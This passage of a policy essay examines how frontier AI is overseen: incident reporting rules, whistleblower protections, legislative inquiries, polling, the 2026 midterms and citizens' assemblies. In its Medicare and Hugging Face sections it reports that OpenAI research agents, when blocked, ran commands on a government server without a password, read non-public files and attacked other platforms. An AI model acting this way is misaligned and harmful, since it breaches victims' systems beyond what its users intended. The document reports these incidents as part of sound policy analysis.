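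The public will see very little of what companies report. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. Readers might learn that four incidents occurred but not which companies were responsible. Reports under the EU code go to the AI Office, which also has to protect confidential information.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A report may describe an unfixed security flaw, and engineers will probably write more candidly if they don't expect their words to be published. American aviation depends on such confidentiality. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons, and the aviation regulator normally doesn't penalise an accidental violation that a pilot promptly reports this way. But an AI company's report might concern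 a danger to people who didn't know they were exposed to it. A regulator could keep the technical details secret for a few months and still tell the public which company had the incident and what kind of harm it risked.

American developers have no general duty under federal law to report safety incidents. The FRONTIER Act would create one, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), and Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan's rewrite would expand that duty. A Senate bill that Mark Warner introduced in July would create only a voluntary reporting system. OpenAI is among those asking Congress for incident-reporting rules, according to *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (Business Standard, 2026). A company that already reports its failures has an interest in such rules because it now gets bad publicity that more secretive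 competitors avoid.

### Staff who speak out

Employees can reveal what official documents leave out, including disagreements about a release. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit papers asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI released former employees from them.

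The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism over risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted protection for staff who went public after other channels had failed.

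The letter pointed to a gap in the law that still exists in most places. Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many worrying decisions about AI are legal. Suppose a researcher believes a model's safeguards would not stop a terrorist from using it to make a pathogen. The chief executive reads her objection, disagrees, and releases the model, as the company's framework allows. No American law limits the risk he may accept, so she has no violation to report. If she gives her evidence to a journalist, the company may be able to fire her and sue her for revealing confidential information.

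SB 53 partly closes this gap. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if she cannot show that the company broke the law. The company may not retaliate against her for reporting this to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

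But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It would not cover an engineer in the sales department who happened to see an alarming memo, or an independent contractor. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments to the bill for narrowing who qualifies and weakening the safeguards. The narrow definition keeps an employee with an ordinary grievance from presenting it as a warning about catastrophe. It also excludes people who might know about a danger that the company has not told its safety staff about.

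A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go much further. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger that AI poses to public safety, even if that failure was legal. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

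Even under a good law, an employee still has to prove why she lost her job. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor other employees can tell who is right, and some employees may decide it is safer to say nothing.

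Staff at frontier companies published another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026, and this time Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The endorsement made it safer for employees to call for caution in public, a real change from the days of lifelong non-disparagement agreements. But a public letter mostly shows what staff think, and much less of the evidence behind their concern. A company can also endorse a general call for caution without changing any particular decision. An employee who objects to a specific upcoming release takes a much greater risk, and the endorsement does not protect her.

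### Questions from legislators

A legislature can ask for information that a company left out of its own report. After OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face attack, senators from both parties sent the company separate requests for information, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). One came from Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a subcommittee on disaster management. He complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" and called its decision to continue testing "reckless". He asked 16 questions and demanded records by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

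A letter from a senator is only a request. If a company refuses, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to provide documents or testimony, but enforcing it through the courts can take years. Lying to a congressional investigation is a crime, so executives have to be more careful when answering a committee than when writing a blog post. Congress can publish what it learns, but it cannot fine the company or stop a model without passing a law.

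Inquiries also depend on elections. Hawley will lose his chairmanship in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate, and his successor can continue his investigation or drop it. AI companies will probably face more questions overall, because Democrats have signalled that they will investigate how companies disclose safety incidents. Lau and colleagues quote Senator Ed Markey joking about how many subpoenas his party will issue. House members from both parties have also formed an AI safety caucus, which will try to establish the causes of AI incidents through its members' contacts in industry and government, but it cannot compel anyone to talk to it as a committee can.

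### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI researchers asked an agent to study public spending on medicine. The agent ran on an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. When the site blocked its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

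The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). The agent got in on 18 June US time, which was 19 June in Australia.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 55 |
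| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 85 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 93 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 98 |
| 6 October | OpenAI faces a parliamentary hearing in Sydney | 110 |
| 23 November | The government releases emails and messages about its response | 158 |

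OpenAI's own publications did not disclose the breach at first. The company had not released the model, so there was no system card, and a card would probably not have covered one research task among billions. OpenAI publicly apologised to Australians in late September, after Albanese had revealed the breach.

OpenAI did report the incident voluntarily, but badly. It emailed an inbox meant for public reports of security flaws, which staff checked only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). A legal deadline of 72 hours would have required OpenAI to report by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. It would not have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI's security team recorded the breach, because the deadline starts only when a company knows about an incident. OpenAI needed better monitoring for that. SB 53 would probably not have required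 a report at all, since nobody died or was hurt and the agent did not come close to causing a catastrophe.

Some OpenAI staff knew about the breach for about four weeks before the company told Australia, but no employee is publicly known to have warned anyone outside. Risking a career over a leak of health statistics would have been hard to justify. SB 53 would not have protected an employee who gave such a warning, because the danger was too small to qualify.

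The parliamentary inquiry produced more information than the other routes had. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Sam Altman declined to appear before the committee on AI and sent Jason Kwon, now OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon apologised and said the company had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone. His staff had treated the breach as a technical problem and contacted technical people. He accepted that this was wrong and promised that OpenAI would in future notify victims even when it had only partial information.

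Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then, OpenAI had found that its agents had gained access to data on at least five Australian government websites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which agents did things their users had not intended. That figure gives some idea of the scale of the problem, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing which organisations OpenAI contacted and what happened to each.

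Parliament also exposed the government's delays. Senator Fatima Payman asked for documents, and the minister responsible for Services Australia released almost 100 pages. These showed that officials took nine days to pass the warning to the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, and that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Albanese was right to criticise OpenAI for taking "way too long", but his own announcement came two weeks after OpenAI's email. He said the government had needed to establish the facts, and Kwon later gave much the same reason for OpenAI's delay.

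### Why the Hugging Face attack came out sooner

The public learned about the attack on Hugging Face much more quickly. OpenAI's agents attacked the platform between 11 and 13 July. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July, ten days after the attack began. On 27 July Hugging Face published a technical timeline, and Reuters later reported that the agents had also compromised a customer of Modal, another technology company.

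The two cases differed mostly because Hugging Face noticed the attack. After Hugging Face announced it, OpenAI could no longer decide in private whether and when to disclose it, and others could compare the two companies' accounts. Services Australia could not give its own account because it did not know that anything had happened.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing its agents' past activity after the Hugging Face attack became public. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or kept quiet about it, Australians might never have heard about the Medicare breach. Many of the organisations that agents might attack have weaker security than Hugging Face, so they may be less likely to notice an intrusion.

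OpenAI has since improved its detection. Kwon told the committee that the company now monitors models in real time during training and tests, and that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet improperly. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he said this had allowed OpenAI to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, the week before the hearing. That is much faster than 84 days, though the better monitoring evidently had not prevented the hack.

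### What Australia did next

The breach gave the government more reason to regulate frontier AI, which Albanese had already promised to do in July. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies. The review recommended considering mandatory reporting, with deadlines, when a model misbehaves or an agent causes a cyber incident. Such a rule would cover events like the Medicare breach, which SB 53 would probably miss. The review also recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents and near misses, but Piper Alderman notes that the government's announcement did not address limits on how officials could use what companies told them. If a company fears that its reports will be used as evidence against it, it may not look as hard for incidents.

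The review also suggested a new crime of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if its model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company intended the harm. The government has not published the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

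OpenAI has faced few consequences in Australia beyond damage to its reputation. In September Albanese said he would seek urgent advice on whether to refer the breach to the federal police. In November the police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. The committee made the company explain itself in public but could not impose a penalty. The government plans to introduce its new rules in Parliament in 2027.

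## Public opinion, elections and citizens' deliberation

The politicians who questioned OpenAI in Sydney could claim to speak for Australians because Australians had elected them, but hardly any of those voters can have had frontier AI in mind. Pollsters can ask people about it directly, but nobody has to act on the answers. Citizens' assemblies give their members time to think before they answer, but these assemblies can usually only advise.

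### What Americans tell pollsters

Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,202 American adults between 24 and 27 September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86 per cent supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent opposed it. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) gives the margin of error as 3.5 percentage points, so chance cannot explain a majority that large.

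The attack doesn't explain the public's preference for caution either, because voters held it beforehand. In December 2025, eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to a rapid advance that would keep America ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. When Gallup offered American adults a similar choice, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent preferred speed.

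Support for a halt depends much more on the wording of the question. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Because the pause covered both, the 63 per cent may include people who object to a data centre near their home and have no opinion about training runs. When Quinnipiac offered four options on pace, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent preferred to slow down. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults from the same month, very few people wanted to stop AI completely.

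Questions about extinction show the same effect. Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent of people were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked people in October to rate the risk of human extinction from AI, 33 per cent called it high, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. These results are compatible, because only 38 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents were "very" concerned, and people can reasonably be somewhat concerned about a disaster they think unlikely.

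None of these questions included a realistic downside to caution. It is easy for a respondent to accept "slower development", but some might hesitate if the pollster asked whether they would wait two more years for a cancer drug. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69 per cent also agreed that it was important to stay ahead of China, but nobody asked them whether they would give up caution or the lead over China if they could not have both. The 86 per cent figure is good evidence that Americans want someone other than the companies to set safety standards, but poor evidence of how much delay they would accept.

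Democrats and Republicans largely agree on AI safeguards but differ more on the speed of development and on international coordination. Gallup found that 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans wanted to keep safety rules. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, which polled voters in June, describes party differences as negligible, but that is not true of attitudes to speed. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in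 ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. A treaty to slow down AI would therefore be much less likely to win support from both parties than a testing requirement.

Pollsters have also asked who should be in charge. The table includes the two Fox News surveys and Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), which surveyed 1,690 adults in June 2026.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
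|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI | Tech industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11%; about 10% want no regulation |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Who should have a great deal of responsibility for it | Tech industry 54%, federal government 51%, states 39% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Who should have the final say on safety | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |

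The industry narrowly came first in December only because Fox News divided government into three answers, which together attracted 61 per cent. The industry came first again in May, when voters could choose more than one body. Verasight asked about authority rather than responsibility, and three times as many people chose the government as chose companies. More than a third were unsure, which is reasonable because few people have had to consider the question.

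In the same survey, 80 per cent supported giving the federal government the power to block a risky system. Many people seem to want the government to have this power even though they don't expect it to use the power well. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked* (2026), 63 per cent of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI.

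### Whether AI moved votes in the 2026 midterms

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. By the next morning they led 228 to 139 in the House and 54 to 44 in the Senate, with several races undecided, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who campaigns for slower AI development, later said they had won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats.

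It is unclear how much AI contributed to the swing to the Democrats. *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory* (St. George, 2026) reports that voters mainly gave prices, Iran and corruption as their reasons. But *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, from the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, cites exit polling in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Both can be true, because voters can call many things a major factor and still base their decision on the price of food. Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the swing, but he has an interest in making AI look important.

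Data centres probably mattered more to voters than the models that companies train in them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61 per cent of adults opposed new data centres in their area, 12 percentage points more than in the spring, while broader views of AI had hardly changed. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how successful Democrats in Texas and Ohio campaigned on unease about data centres. A Texan who switched parties over her electricity bill gave the winner no indication of how much risk from AI models she would accept.

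Democrats did well almost everywhere, so a list of winners cannot show whether campaigning on AI helped candidates. It would be better to compare candidates who campaigned on AI with similar candidates in similar seats who did not.

### Company money on both sides

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal rules. Its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, whose backers include Anthropic and Dario Amodei, wants stricter rules. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

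| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future had a success rate of 85 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for Public First, but many of its candidates had safe seats and would have won anyway. It did badly in close contests. It spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted twelve competitive races where AI or cryptocurrency groups had spent money and results were in by the next morning. The groups' side had lost nine of them.

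Money did not guarantee victory for the other side either. Alex Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary in June although Public First spent $15 million supporting him, nearly twice the $8 million Leading the Future spent opposing him. His defeat may still have discouraged other legislators from writing similar laws. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, accused Leading the Future of trying to intimidate them.

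Amodei and Brockman help run companies that make decisions about AI risk, and both were paying to influence who would write the rules for those decisions. Public First's support for stricter rules makes Amodei's spending easier to defend, since those rules would bind his own company. But a legislator who owes her seat partly to Anthropic's money may find it harder to oppose the version of a law that Anthropic prefers.

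### What the new Congress can do

From January, an AI bill will normally need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will have to win over four Republicans, which is feasible. To override a veto, they would need two-thirds of each chamber, which means every Democrat plus 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Trump told the New York Times after the election that he had "total veto power" and that Democrats would have to come to him.

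Wiblin suggests several ways Congress could act despite the threat of a presidential veto. It could begin with measures that already have support in both parties, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft. He thinks whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting might also attract enough votes to survive a veto. The Senate could refuse to confirm officials whose views on AI it dislikes, and committees could question company representatives under oath. Congress could also add AI provisions to bills that a president is reluctant to veto, such as the annual defence bill.

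Even that last method might not work. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode the veto, but both parties wanted that bill for other reasons. If Democrats added a strict AI rule, some Republicans might abandon the whole bill.

The most realistic gains are therefore more information and more money for government testers, who would still have no power to stop a model. A law giving them that power would need either Trump's signature or about 50 Republicans willing to defy him.

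### How a citizens' assembly works

Voters choose a representative based on their views on every issue at once, and most never study AI. A citizens' assembly is a small group asked to study one subject and make recommendations on behalf of everyone else. Organisers usually invite thousands of randomly chosen households, then draw lots among the people who accept to pick perhaps 100 members who together match the population in age, sex, region and education. They pay the members' expenses and often a fee, because otherwise few people with low incomes or small children could attend.

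The members then meet over several weekends. They hear from experts and campaigners who disagree with one another, question them, and can often ask for other witnesses. They discuss the evidence in small groups, where a facilitator keeps confident people from doing all the talking. At the end they vote on recommendations and publish them with their reasons.

In 2016, Ireland convened an assembly of 99 members of the public, chaired by a judge, to consider abortion. After five weekends of hearings, 64 per cent of the members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, and in the referendum of May 2018, 66 per cent of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly had no power to change the law, but its members reached much the same view as the country did a year later.

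A citizens' assembly on frontier AI could make the value judgement that companies now make for everyone. Its members might hear from a biosecurity specialist and from a patient waiting for a new drug, then recommend a limit on how much a model may add to the yearly risk of a deliberate epidemic. Companies release models too often for an assembly to review each one, but a regulator could apply the recommended limit for several years before another assembly reconsidered it.

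### What companies have tried

AI companies have run smaller exercises, mostly about how models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They invited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to represent the population, to help write principles for a model. The participants proposed 1,127 statements online and voted on one another's. Researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "public constitution" and trained a model on it.

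Abiri recounts that about half of the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social dimensions than a model trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri complains that Anthropic then ignored the experiment and did not mention it in its 2026 constitution. This is a little unfair, because in 2024 the company added a disability rights principle from the experiment to the constitution for Claude 3. But Anthropic chose that principle itself, and the participants could not require it to adopt any of the others.

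The table compares this experiment with four others.

| Experiment | Participants | Procedure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Proposed principles and voted on them | A research model; one principle in Claude 3's constitution |
| OpenAI, Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | Ten teams with $100,000 each | Tested ways to collect public views | A new OpenAI team to work on public input; no binding results |
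| Meta, Community Forum on generative AI, 2023 | About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Surveys before and after small-group discussions and questions to experts | Advice to Meta |
| Collective Intelligence Project, Global Dialogues, from 2024 | About 1,000 people from dozens of countries in each round | Answered questions online and voted on others' answers | Public data that companies may use |
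| OpenAI, collective alignment survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people from several countries | Compared and rated models' answers | Some changes to OpenAI's written rules for its models |

Meta's forum came closest to a citizens' assembly, because participants talked with one another and with experts before giving their final opinions. They discussed, for example, whether a chatbot should remember earlier conversations or imitate a person. OpenAI's 2025 survey had the clearest effect on a company's rules, though OpenAI decided which of the public's disagreements to act on.

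None of these exercises addressed how much risk a company may impose. The closest was another 2023 project, in which the Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI asked roughly 1,000 Americans which AI risks worried them most. Their answers could help a company decide which harms to test for, but not when a model is too dangerous to release.

Microsoft AI, Microsoft's model development division, held a public comment period in 2026. Anyone can take part in an open consultation, but most participants are people who hear about it and already care about the subject. When an American federal agency asks for comments on a proposed rule, it has to respond to the important ones, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency does not. A company has no such duty unless it accepts one.

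### Abiri's proposal for public authorship

Abiri proposes "Public Constitutional AI", in which citizens would help draft the principles that companies use to train their models. Public bodies could interpret those principles in particular cases, much as courts interpret a constitution, and the law could require frontier companies to train their models accordingly. He presents this as one possible design and says the right form is still unsettled.

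In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that a company cannot make its power legitimate simply by copying a court's procedure. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about posts on its platforms and publishes reasons, as a court does. Abiri thinks such a body can make decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify Meta's power to make rules for so much of the world's speech. He wants institutions that the public already recognises to write the rules, explain them in terms ordinary people understand, and let anyone affected challenge them before an impartial reviewer.

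A serious problem with the proposal is that a government that can write a model's principles can also write propaganda into them. China's regulator already controls what chatbots may say about politics, and an elected government might be tempted to do something similar. In the United States, constitutional free speech protections could also block some rules about a model's answers. Abiri's public could avoid much of these problems by writing rules against specific harms, such as helping to make a weapon, and none about political opinions.

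Public authorship would also leave much of the risk decision unresolved. A constitution could prohibit a model from ever helping with a pathogen, but training does not guarantee that the model will obey. Someone would still have to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure was low enough for release, and have the power to block the release if it was not. The proposal is better suited to governing how a model is meant to behave than to limiting the danger when it behaves otherwise.

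### Expertise, token consultation and who counts as the public

Critics of public participation point out that ordinary people know little about AI. That is a good reason not to ask them whether a safeguard works, but a much weaker reason not to ask how much risk they would accept. Juries decide difficult cases after hearing experts disagree. But the Irish assembly was familiar with the subject of abortion, whereas the basic facts about AI risk are in dispute, so whoever chose the witnesses for an assembly on AI could easily steer the result. A company that organised an assembly on its own models should not choose the witnesses.

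A sponsor can also consult people for show. In 2019 France convened 150 citizens, chosen by lot, to propose ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. The members met again in 2021 and rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. They could at least embarrass Macron, because he had made his promise publicly.

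Facebook went further and promised to be bound by its users' votes, but on terms that made a binding vote very unlikely. Its 2009 rules made a vote on its policies binding only if 30 per cent of users took part. In 2012 about 670,000 people voted, and most of them opposed the company's proposed changes, which included abolishing such votes. Facebook had about a billion users, so turnout was far below the 300 million required, and the company made the changes.

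A company or government that wanted to avoid this could commit in advance to either adopt each recommendation or publish its reason for rejecting it. The commitment would be stronger if someone else could enforce it. For example, a legislature could bar a regulator from setting a looser risk limit than an assembly had recommended unless the legislature voted to allow it.

It is hard to decide which public to consult about an AI system used in many countries. Every participant in Collective Constitutional AI was American, although people in dozens of countries use Claude. If organisers chose 100 people from the whole world in proportion to population, only about four would be American. The Global Assembly of 2021 did something similar for climate change, bringing together 100 people from places chosen by a lottery weighted by population. They produced a declaration for that year's climate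 summit, but there was no world legislature to turn it into law.

Each national government could consult its own people about which models to allow on its market, as the EU can already do through its institutions. That would not protect people abroad from a disaster that began in the United States. An American assembly could count foreign deaths equally with American ones when it recommended a limit, and it could invite foreign witnesses. Foreigners, children and people not yet born would still have no vote.
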